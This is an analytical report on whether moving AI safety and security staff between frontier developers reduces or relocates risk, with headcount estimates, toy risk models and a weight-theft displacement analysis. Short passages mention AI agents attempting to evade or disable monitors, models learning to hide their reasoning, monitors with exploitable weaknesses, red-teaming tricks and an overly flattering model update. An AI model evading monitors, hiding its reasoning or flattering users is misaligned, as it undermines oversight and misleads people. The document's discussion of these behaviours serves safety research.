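# Whether moving safety and security staff between AI developers reduces risk or relocates it

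## Who the specialists are, how many there are and how they move

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026) are the best-known examples. Most of their technical staff work on making models more capable or selling them. A much smaller group works on keeping the models from causing harm. Safety specialists try to make models behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities and build safeguards against misuse. Security specialists protect a developer's models, code and systems from outsiders and from malicious or careless insiders.

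AI developers compete for safety and security specialists. When a specialist moves from one developer to another, the new employer is presumably better protected, but the old one may be worse protected, so the public may be no safer. The same problem can arise without a change of employer, such as when one organisation lends a specialist to another. Reallocation is the general term for any shift of a specialist's work from protecting one developer to protecting another.

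### What the jobs involve

Alignment researchers look for training methods that give a model the goals and habits its developer intends, and for ways to check whether the training worked. University groups do some of this work on models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Other work requires access to a developer's internal systems. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades developers on safety and prints their answers to a survey, contains an example. OpenAI reported there that it had accidentally graded some released models on their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Safety researchers generally want to leave that reasoning ungraded, because grading it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI fixed the faulty part of the training system and found no clear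 sign of damage. Someone without access to that system could hardly have found the fault and couldn't have fixed it.

Dangerous-capability evaluators test how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and what it could do if it acted on its own. A common method is red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning among the techniques. Anyone with an account can try those. But a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so evaluators measuring the worst case need a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it used such "helpful-only" versions to evaluate GPT-5.5. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was going to publish,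 it also trained the model on biological and cyber tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Outside evaluators get a helpful-only version only if the developer gives them one, and Kumari notes that much of the testing still happens inside the companies.

Staff who work on misuse safeguards build filters that screen requests and answers, look for abusive accounts, and maintain the tools for quickly restricting or withdrawing a model. OpenAI has rolled back at least one update, which had made GPT-4o overly flattering. Nearly all of this work happens inside the developer, because the safeguards are part of its products.

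Security engineers control who and what can reach the model's weights, harden the servers and fix flaws in the code. The weights matter most because anyone who copies them has the model. Outsiders can help a little, and OpenAI pays them to report vulnerabilities through a bug bounty, but fixing those vulnerabilities takes someone with access. Insider-risk staff have perhaps the most sensitive access of all, because they decide how much any one employee can reach alone and check the logs when something looks odd.

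Safety work and security work are getting harder to tell apart now that models act as agents inside the companies that build them. Kumari describes an October 2026 OpenAI publication on testing the company's monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors. Someone who builds such a monitor is doing alignment work and also something very like insider-risk work.

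How much this work helps other developers varies a lot. They can use a published method or an open tool, such as the evaluations OpenAI has been making open source, which test how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. Checking one company's releases or guarding its servers does not protect other developers.

### How many there are

Nobody knows, and the developers won't say. Two public estimates exist, and they differ in almost every choice that matters.

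*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field had about 600 technical staff in September 2025, plus about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The post lists 70 organisations that do or did technical safety work, a few of them now closed, and estimates the number of full-time equivalents at each (two half-time people make one). McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. McAleese told a commenter that the final figure for each organisation was "an intuitive guess".

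The guesses for the developers are low: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. That makes 90, or about 15% of the technical total. The figures for three external evaluators, organisations outside the developers that test models or audit safety measures, add up to 100: 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research.

Commenters objected especially to the developer figures. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese answered that the count covers teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and conceded that it could miss many staff who spend some of their time on safety. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up with each revision, and estimated that the current total might be too low by 50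 to 100%. Commenting on a second copy of the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an academic argued that the post measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, which leaves out university researchers who don't use the "AI safety" label. The post also overcounts in places. A member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. On balance, the true number is probably higher than 600, though it's hard to say by how much.

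The other estimate starts from the developers' own staff. The companies declined to give the columnist Parmy Olson numbers for a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, so Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. According to the full text, which Mint republished as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four together employed more than 11,000, so the share is at most about 3.4%.

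Glass.ai used a generous definition that included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and even bug-bounty participants, who aren't employees. It looked for work ranging from alignment and security to preventing harm to users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic nonetheless all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risk, because safety work is spread across its teams. That could well be true, but a company would say the same if it weren't, and nobody can check the claim without a figure from Anthropic.

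Adding these estimates together would count many of the same people twice, and they are not comparable enough to show a trend. They put Anthropic at 40 and 119 people, six months apart, but most of that gap surely comes from the definitions rather than hiring. One estimate includes Meta and leaves out xAI, and the other does the reverse. Neither gives a separate figure for security specialists at the developers, so there is no public headcount for one of the two groups this report covers.

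Percentages also depend heavily on the date chosen, because the companies are growing so fast. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) cites a securities filing that put Anthropic's workforce at about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. The 119 people would be nearly 13% of the earlier workforce and a little over 2% of the later one.

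Olson's figures seem to be the most recent headcount that covers several developers. Job advertisements are more up to date but are a poor substitute for a headcount. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* points to a daily archive of those at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Epoch AI warns that a team with 20 open roles may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that one listing can lead to ten hires or none.

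Newer evidence on how far the developers differ comes from grades rather than headcounts. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall and xAI an F, and wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. xAI hadn't answered the institute's survey or replied to Olson, which may explain some of the missing evidence. Still, the gap between a developer with at least a hundred safety staff and one with no visible team is much larger than any plausible counting error.

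### Why there aren't more of them

Safety specialists are harder to hire than salespeople, whose numbers a developer can probably double within a year. The main shortage is of senior specialists. Research fellowships produce plenty of beginners, but beginners need someone experienced to set problems and catch mistakes, and every organisation is already trying to hire people who can do that. Teams short of supervisors then prefer candidates who need little supervision, which keeps out juniors who might have become supervisors themselves.

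Some of the skill also comes only from working on frontier models. Kumari points out that current models carry out tasks in several steps, use tools and remember long conversations, so a risk may not show up in the answer to any single question. Someone who has only tested last year's models with single prompts hasn't practised what the job now requires. Most people first encounter helpful-only models, training systems and internal agents as employees of a developer or of an evaluator that a developer trusts.

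Security is a partial exception. Banks, cloud companies and governments have trained security engineers for decades, and a developer can hire from them without taking anyone from a rival. But it can't easily find someone there who also knows how a frontier developer trains, stores and serves its models.

McAleese fitted a curve to the size of the technical safety field and got growth of about 21% a year, or roughly 40% over 21 months. In the 21 months to September 2026, Anthropic's whole staff grew more than fivefold. To keep the same share of safety specialists throughout, Anthropic would have needed more than five times as many, while the field they came from grew by less than half. The comparison is rough, since McAleese's curve ends in 2025 and probably misses people, and a developer can also retrain its own engineers. But a company growing that fast will be strongly tempted to hire specialists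 who already work somewhere else. Higher pay and new training programmes may enlarge the pool in time, though not within the few months a developer has to fill a post.

### How a specialist's work changes place

Specialists, or their work, move between organisations in several ways, and these differ in what the old employer loses and for how long.

- A specialist resigns and another developer hires them. The old employer loses all of that person's local work, usually at short notice. Some who resign don't go to a rival at all, in which case one developer loses protection and no other gains any.
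- A group leaves together, because a rival recruits a whole team or because its members start something new. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 and co-founded Anthropic, so here the destination was a developer that hadn't existed before. A team takes its working habits along as well as its members' skills, and the colleagues who might have covered for one departure are gone too.
- An employer lends a specialist to another organisation for a fixed time, with a right to return. This is a secondment. The lender's loss is temporary, and the specialist may come back knowing more.
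- An external evaluator places its own staff inside a developer. In September 2026 Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* describes the access Amodei proposed as permanent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through Anthropic's securities filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company will take in such evaluators whether or not its rivals do.
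- A specialist moves to or from a government body or a nonprofit. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to the company's own nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, to lead its work on AI resilience, which includes support for independent testing and safety research. Work of that kind may protect several developers at once, or none of them very directly.

Placing staff from evaluation organizations such as METR inside developers takes no one from another developer, but it leaves those staff less time for their organization's other work. These organizations are small: McAleese counted 31 people at METR, so placing five at each of four developers would take 20 of them. METR may well have grown since then.

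### The offset ratio

When a security engineer leaves one AI developer for another, the new employer may become harder to steal from, but risk may rise elsewhere. The old employer has lost a defender, and thieves who find the new employer too difficult may try a third company.

The offset ratio is the risk that a move adds elsewhere divided by the risk that it removes at the destination. Risk here means expected harm, the probability of each bad outcome times how bad it would be. Both changes are measured against what would have happened if the specialist had stayed. If a move removes ten units of risk at the destination and adds four elsewhere, the ratio is 0.4 and total risk falls by six units. At a ratio of 1, the move has only relocated the risk. Above 1, total risk has risen, even though the hiring developer is safer.

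The ratio can fall below zero if the specialist's work at the new employer also makes others safer, such as through a tool that everyone can use. It is undefined when the new employer gains nothing, because that gain is the denominator. In that case, any harm elsewhere is a pure loss.

Nobody has measured an offset ratio for a real move between AI developers. Headcounts can't provide one because they don't measure how much risk each person removes, and there's little reason to think one more safety researcher removes as much risk at a developer with 119 as at one with hardly any. The question is whether moves between developers usually have a ratio below 1, and what raises or lowers it.

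## When a move lowers total risk

Whether a move has an offset ratio below 1 depends mainly on how much risk each developer still has left to remove. A small model shows why, though it leaves out some important factors, such as attackers choosing their targets. It also identifies the quantities needed to answer the question, which no one knows.

### The arithmetic of a move

Suppose developer i causes a catastrophe with probability

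p_i = a_i · exp(−s_i / k)

where

- a_i is the probability if the developer had no safety or security specialists at all,
- s_i is its effective number of specialists (an experienced one may count as several beginners),
- k sets how quickly extra specialists stop helping.

With k = 50, each extra specialist removes about 2% of the remaining risk, and fifty together cut the risk to a little over a third of what it was. So the first specialist at a developer removes much more risk than the hundredth.

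The exponential is a convenient choice that nobody has checked against data. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar form in an economic model of racing AI companies, where a stock of safety knowledge S multiplies the danger by exp(−S).

Differentiating p_i with respect to s_i shows that one more specialist lowers developer i's risk by about p_i / k. A specialist who leaves A for B therefore raises A's risk by about p_A / k. At B the same person lowers risk by about e · p_B / k, where e is their effectiveness at B relative to A (1 means equally effective). The sum of the two risks falls when

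e · p_B > p_A.

If k differs between the developers, each side is divided by its own developer's k. Headcount and inherent danger matter only through p, the risk that remains after the existing staff have done their work.

In an example with made-up figures, both developers would have a 10% risk without specialists, k is 50, and A has 100 specialists to B's 10. Ten equally effective people then move from A to B. In a second version, A's models are more dangerous, so the risk without specialists is 30% at A and 3% at B, and everything else is the same.

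| | Specialists at A and B | Risk at A | Risk at B | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal danger, before | 100 and 10 | 1.35% | 8.19% | 9.54% |
| Equal danger, after | 90 and 20 | 1.65% | 6.70% | 8.36% |
| A more dangerous, before | 100 and 10 | 4.06% | 2.46% | 6.52% |
| A more dangerous, after | 90 and 20 | 4.96% | 2.01% | 6.97% |

When the developers are equally dangerous, A's risk rises by 0.30 percentage points and B's falls by 1.48, so the offset ratio is 0.20. The move lowers total risk unless the movers are less than about 19% as effective at B as they were at A.

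When A is the more dangerous developer, the offset ratio is about 2. B has a tenth of A's staff, but it also has less risk left to remove. In that case, the useful move is from B to A. Sending all ten of B's specialists to A would lower the sum from 6.52% to 6.32%, even though B would have none left.

For a move of m equally effective people, the offset ratio is exactly (p_A / p_B) · exp(m / k), where p_A and p_B are the risks before the move. The ratio gets worse as m grows, because each departure raises A's risk by more than the last and each arrival lowers B's risk by less. The summed risk is lowest when both developers have the same remaining risk, if a split can achieve that. If the two developers are equally dangerous, that split gives each 55 specialists and a summed risk of 6.66%.

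### How the developers' risks combine

If the developers' failures are independent, adding their risks slightly overstates the probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, because it double-counts the case where both do. In the equal-danger example, the move lowers that probability from 9.43% to 8.25%, so adding the risks is a good approximation when they are this small. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume independence in the base case of a model in which developers divide computing power between safety and performance.

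Other ways of combining the risks change the answer much more. Economists would call protection from an AI catastrophe a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that people's contributions to a public good often don't add up, though the usual assumption is that they do. Under a weakest-link rule, the public gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when anyone's effort might win a single great prize.

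If one developer were far more likely than the others to cause a catastrophe, total risk would depend almost entirely on that developer. In the equal-danger example, the larger of the two risks falls from 8.19% to 6.70%, and A's loss of specialists doesn't matter as long as A stays safer than B. But the riskiest developer isn't always the one with the fewest specialists. In the second version it is A, despite its staff of 100, and the move raises A's risk from 4.06% to 4.96%.

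Diminishing returns already bring the ordinary sum partway to this case. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) studies "weaker-link" goods, for which small contributions matter more than large ones but don't fully determine the outcome. The exponential formula has the same property, which gets stronger as k gets smaller.

Hirshleifer also found that people tend to underprovide public goods less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and more under best-shot. A developer that knows it's the weakest link can't rely on anyone else's safety team, which gives it a reason to hire its own. But it will only see that reason if it believes in the danger, and a careless developer may be careless because it doesn't.

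It is also possible that only the leader matters, because the first developer to build some very powerful system determines what happens next. Jensen and colleagues' alternative case has this form: only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, so each developer's risk counts in proportion to its chance of winning. Call those chances w_A and w_B. The rule for a small move becomes

w_B · e · p_B > w_A · p_A.

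If the race has only two entrants and the move doesn't change their odds, the ten-person move in the equal-danger example lowers total risk whenever B has more than about a 17% chance of winning. When A is the more dangerous developer, B's chance has to be above about 67%. Moving people to a developer that certainly won't win doesn't lower total risk in such a race, however badly that developer needs them.

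Best-shot would apply if one sufficiently safe developer could protect everyone from the others' mistakes, for instance by using its models to defend against theirs. It differs from the leader-only case because the leader may well not be the most careful developer. Under best-shot, taking people from A is a mistake, because only A's risk matters, and the move raises it from 1.35% to 1.65%. A commenter on the researcher Mark Xu's post *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* leaned this way, arguing that "having at least one" good developer seemed valuable but admitting it was hard to say why. The reason matters, because having one good developer doesn't help much unless it has some way to protect people from the bad ones.

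### One failure or several

So far we have treated specialists as interchangeable. Another commenter on the same post thought the right allocation depends on whether safety at a developer is more of an "O-ring" process or a "Swiss-cheese" process.

The first name comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, and ultimately from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In Kremer's model a product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the expected share of the product's value that survives their work. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

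n · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

where B is output per worker when every task goes perfectly. A mistake in any task can ruin the whole product. Two mediocre workers can't replace one good one, because adding people doesn't make the critical task any more likely to succeed.

Because workers' skills multiply, a better worker adds most where their colleagues are already skilled. Firms with strong staff therefore offer the most for another strong worker, and Kremer shows that in equilibrium people of similar skill work together. This seems to support concentrating safety specialists at one developer.

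In the Swiss-cheese model of safety, by contrast, each defence has holes, and harm gets through only if the holes line up. A misuse filter may miss a request that account monitoring then catches. If the layers fail independently, the probability of harm is the product of their failure rates, so a good layer reduces risk most where the other layers are weak. The exponential formula amounts to this case, with each specialist as a layer that stops about 2% of what gets past the others.

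Suppose two developers each have two safety jobs, and there are four people to fill them. Two of the people fail 1% of the time and the other two fail 10% of the time.

| | Strong pair together | One strong person at each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One failure is enough: risk at each developer | 1.99% and 19% | 10.9% and 10.9% |
| One failure is enough: sum | 20.99% | 21.8% |
| Both layers must fail: risk at each developer | 0.01% and 1% | 0.1% and 0.1% |
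| Both layers must fail: sum | 1.01% | 0.2% |

With layers, spreading the strong people cuts the summed risk to a fifth. Concentrating them is slightly better with O-rings, but even that gain is doubtful, because the probability that at least one developer fails is 20.6% under both arrangements. Avoiding every failure requires all four jobs to be done right, wherever each person works. Kremer's argument for concentration works for firms because one good product has value even if another firm's product is worthless. That reason disappears if one catastrophe anywhere is about as bad as two, but it returns in the best-shot case, where the aim is to have one developer that gets everything right.

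Real developers have some of each. An unprotected copy of the weights can make every other protection pointless, while several filters in a row do back each other up. Layers can also fail together. A reader of Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* pointed out that many monitors for AI agents have exploitable weaknesses, and worried that models' improved hacking could remove much of the benefit. A model that learns to defeat one monitor may then defeat several, so a developer with five similar layers is worse protected than the multiplication suggests.

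Another argument for concentration doesn't depend on O-rings. One reply to Xu's post mentioned compounding returns to having many strong researchers in one place, who learn from each other and give each other feedback. If returns do compound, the exponential is wrong for small teams, where the tenth person may add more than the first. A lone specialist who joins a developer with no safety team might then achieve almost nothing, while a group of ten might do well. This could reverse the earlier result that small moves have better ratios than big ones.

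### Exportable work

Some of what specialists produce helps every developer. Suppose a share x of each person's work is exportable and the rest is local. If n_i specialists work at developer i and N work at all developers together, then

s_i = (1 − x) · n_i + x · N.

Moving a specialist between developers changes n_i but not N, so location matters only for the share 1 − x. At x = 1, a specialist would have the same effect at any developer.

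With x at one half, the summed risk in the equal-danger example starts at 4.24%, much lower than before, because B benefits from what A's hundred people publish. The ten-person move lowers it to 4.08%, a reduction of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 1.18 when all the work was local. The offset ratio also worsens, from 0.20 to 0.45, because B's remaining risk no longer exceeds A's by as much.

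This assumes that people keep publishing after they move. If the ten do only local work at B, the sum falls only slightly, from 4.24% to 4.22%, and the offset ratio is about 0.95. Any third developer that relied on their published work would lose as well, which could easily turn the small gain into a loss. So the new employer's publication policy may matter as much as its need for staff.

Another commenter on Xu's post argued for alignment research "conducted wherever", provided it is published. That's mostly right, but where researchers work still affects how well they can do even fully exportable research. Someone in the same discussion guessed that Anthropic gives its safety researchers more computing power per person than Google DeepMind does. If a move halves a researcher's output, everyone who would have used that research gets half as much of it.

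### Who fills the empty chair

The example also assumes that A never replaces the ten people who leave. If A fills half their posts with equally good people from outside the field, such as bank security engineers, its risk rises by 0.14 percentage points instead of 0.30, and the offset ratio halves to about 0.10. Much of the improvement then comes from the five new people the move has brought into the field.

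Suppose A instead fills all ten posts from a third developer, C, which started out exactly like B, with ten specialists and a risk that would be 10% without them. A's risk returns to where it began. C's risk rises from 8.19% to 10%, which is more than B's risk fell, so the offset ratio for the whole chain is about 1.2. Looking only at A and B would miss this increase. The loss ends up with whichever developer can't attract replacements, and that may well be the one where it does the most harm.

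The effect also depends on what B would have done without the move. If B would have hired five equally good people from outside the field, the move adds only five specialists to B, and the offset ratio rises from 0.20 to over 0.4. B might also respond to the new arrivals by cutting its own planned safety work. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this crowding out and distinguishes it from the possibility that a safer developer takes on more dangerous projects.

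Replacing someone also takes time. A post left empty for six months does more damage if A releases a major model during that time, and an annual average would hide the difference.

### When better safety buys speed

A developer whose models have become safer may decide that it can now train or release more capable ones. This is called risk compensation. The standard example is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training models on human feedback, which makes them more reliable, may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

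The post models a single developer with no rivals. The developer wants both a high probability of survival and high capability, and safety work reduces how much each step in capability lowers the probability of survival. In the post's simplest case, the developer thinks life without AI would be as bad as the catastrophe itself. It then responds to safety work by increasing capability until the probability of survival is back where it started. If the developer thinks life without AI would be better than the catastrophe, which is the more plausible assumption, safety work can lower the probability of survival, because a developer that would otherwise have built nothing dangerous now finds it worthwhile to try.

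These results depend on the benefits of capability growing without limit. According to the post, if the benefits level off, the relationship between safety work and survival should be U-shaped, as with aircraft. Almost nobody would fly if planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, so early safety improvements probably led to more crashes in total. Later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight, because the gains from flying recklessly were limited.

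Competition gives companies another reason to use a safety gain to move faster. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of this trade-off between safety and performance, which Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies AI competition, turned into an interactive tool. In the model, a curve shows the highest performance available at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shared with every company shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. Rivalry then pushes each company along the new curve towards more performance and more risk, which in some cases cancels the whole safety gain.

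The exception is a company already at its "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive. It can't use extra safety to go faster, so its risk falls. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies aren't safety-conscious, because such companies are already going as fast as they can, while a company that has been holding back out of caution has room to speed up. This favours moving staff to reckless developers, provided those developers let them do useful work.

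Gan quantifies a similar effect. In the main scenario, three companies race through a period of rapid AI progress, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut this to 63% if the companies kept the same pace. Instead, they raise the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing offset between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Gan describes the figures as a scenario, not as estimates, and the calculation improves safety research at every company at once. It's still a useful example of a speed-up that offsets a substantial part of the safety benefit without cancelling it.

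Suppose that changes in speed offset 30% of any change in safety. If B speeds up and A, having lost ten people, slows down to match, B's gain and A's loss in the equal-danger example both shrink by 30%. The offset ratio stays at 0.20 and the total gain falls from 1.18 percentage points to 0.83. If B speeds up but competition keeps A from slowing down, the ratio rises to 0.29 and the total gain is 0.74 points. The second case seems more realistic for developers in a close race. The move still lowers total risk in both cases, but in the second, a move with an original ratio just below 1 would raise it.

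Helping one developer can also change what the other does. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer that gets cheaper computing power can use it for safety or performance, and its rival may respond by cutting corners to keep up. As a result, helping a somewhat more safety-conscious developer often raises total risk. When safety gets much harder as performance rises, helping the more productive developer is generally better than helping the one behind, because a comfortable lead takes pressure off the leader. In the most extreme cases Jensen and colleagues tried, a moderate subsidy to anyone was worse than none. They tested these claims by solving the model for many combinations of values but didn't prove them. Computing power is easier to redirect towards performance than an alignment researcher is, so the effect should be weaker for staff.

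*Information in risky technology races*, a post about a related model, also favours the leader when the losers of a race can cause a disaster. In that case, it advises policymakers to concentrate on the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. This is nearly the opposite of the weakest-link advice, and the post cautions against relying too heavily on any one model.

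The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that split scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on how many companies are competing. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the same work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, since each then has room to pursue safety as well as capability.

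Adding safety staff probably won't end a race by itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the danger is low enough, neither company gains by slowing down alone, so racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

Extra speed can help when it goes to what Redwood Research calls a "rushed reasonable developer", one that cares about the right risks but fears a less careful rival catching up. Making such a developer more productive leads it to spend more on safety, as long as extra speed has diminishing returns for it. A developer that acts mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or its own poorly informed staff is less predictable. It may adopt whatever looks good to them, and new specialists could spend their time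 on measures that barely reduce risk, which the model represents as a low e.

### What nobody has measured

Headcounts give a rough idea of s for a real developer, although even those are disputed. Nobody has measured a developer's danger without specialists, how safety improves with staff (k), how effective people are after a move, the exportable share of their work, or how much safety developers give back as speed. Nobody knows which rule for combining risks is right either. Jensen and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does. The effect of staff on safety seems to be even less studied.

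The offset ratio depends on k and on how dangerous A is relative to B. It stays the same if both developers are ten times as dangerous as assumed, as long as the probabilities are small enough to add. The table below repeats the ten-person move, from a developer with 100 specialists to one with 10, for different values of k.

| k | Remaining risk that each specialist removes | Offset ratio if A and B are equally dangerous | How many times as dangerous as B A must be for the gain to vanish |
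| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | about 5% | 0.02 | 55 |
| 50 | about 2% | 0.20 | 5 |
| 200 | about 0.5% | 0.67 | 1.5 |

If the developers are equally dangerous, the move lowers total risk at every value of k, because A still has more specialists afterwards than B had before. But the developer with the bigger safety team may also have the more capable models, which can do more damage if something goes wrong. This would hardly matter at k = 20, but at k = 200 the move would leave total risk unchanged if A were just one and a half times as dangerous as B, and a gap of that size wouldn't be surprising.

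## How moving security staff redirects attackers

Thieves choose their targets, so one AI developer's security can affect the risk of theft at another, which isn't usually true of accidents. If security engineers leave developer A for developer B, a thief who was planning to rob B may rob A instead. Criminologists call this displacement, a term that also covers attackers changing their timing or method after a target becomes better defended.

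### The thief's choice

Suppose a thief can make only one serious attempt to steal a developer's model weights. The thief attacks the developer with the highest V × q, where V is the value of the weights to the thief and q is the chance of getting them. For simplicity, the harm to the public from a theft also equals V. Using invented figures, V is 100 for developer A and 80 for developer B.

| | A: chance and expected loss if attacked | B: chance and expected loss if attacked | Thief attacks | Expected loss |
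| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the move | 10%, 10 | 20%, 16 | B | 16 |
| After the whole group moves to B | 15%, 15 | 12%, 9.6 | A | 15 |
| After about half the group moves | 12.6%, 12.6 | 15.8%, 12.6 | Either | 12.6 |

When the whole group moves to B, B becomes much safer and the thief targets A instead. The move removes 16 units of expected loss at B and adds 15 at A, so the offset ratio is 0.94. Anyone judging by B alone would miss this switch and expect the loss to fall from 16 to 9.6.

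Moving about half as many people works better, if the thief's chances of success change in proportion to the number who move. A and B are then equally attractive, and moving more or fewer people would give the thief a better target. A third developer can limit this benefit. If C's weights are worth 70 and the thief has a 20% chance of getting them, the expected loss from an attack on C is 14, and moving staff between A and B can't bring the thief's best option below that.

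The ratio can easily go above 1. If the departures raised the chance of theft at A to 18%, the loss would be 18 and the ratio about 1.13. The loss and ratio are the same if A's chance rises only to 15% but its stolen model would do 120 units of harm and is still worth 100 to the thief.

This assumes the thief knows the chances of success. Outsiders may be able to see on LinkedIn that a security team has shrunk, but not whether the people who left were important, so some thieves will keep targeting B out of ignorance.

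### When attackers don't switch

Displacement is weak when the developers' models differ a lot in value. If A's weights were worth only 50, the thief's expected gain from attacking A would be 7.5 after the whole group moved, so the thief would stay at B and the expected loss would fall to 9.6. If A's weights were worth 200, the thief would already have been attacking A, at an expected loss of 20. Moving the group to B would raise that loss to 30 with no offsetting benefit, because nobody was attacking B. So it is usually a bad idea to take security staff from the developer with the most valuable model, even if it has plenty.

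Some attackers can't switch targets or don't need to. A disgruntled employee can usually reach only one employer's systems. A spy agency may want one particular unreleased model, or it may have enough people to attack every developer at once. An agency that attacks both A and B expects to gain 26 before the move and 24.6 after it, for an offset ratio of 0.78.

Thieves also give up if the best target isn't worth the trouble. Suppose this one gives up whenever no developer offers at least 13. Moving half the group brings A and B down to 12.6, and the expected loss drops to zero. Moving the whole group doesn't deter the thief, because A still offers 15, and neither move works if C offers 14. The thief stops switching between developers only when all of them offer less than 13.

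### The security levels

The usual yardstick for such thresholds comes from the research organisation RAND (2024), which defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

| Level | Attackers the defences can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
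| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more at higher levels. Some thought level 3 measures were enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. If they are right, moving a few engineers between developers would leave q about the same.

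Level 3 also requires a security team with concrete experience of advanced attackers such as state hackers, and level 4 requires more of that experience. These requirements give developers a reason to recruit from intelligence agencies.

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for it on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from the developers. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to $1 billion. The design keeps the developer's internal network disconnected from the outside world and isolates the weights further within it.

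The task force wants developers to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Suitable buildings and chips take years to plan and make, so the first draft concentrates on those. A developer can't get them by hiring a rival's security team, although it needs people who know what to order.

### Where the developers stand

Security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The rating fits Anthropic's August risk report, as described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic conceded there that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, and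 added that no leading developer had reached the level required. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that model security is a main priority and that the company uses several layers of protection.

Anthropic has promised to protect its current models from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but from state programmes only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this scope from the company's security standard.

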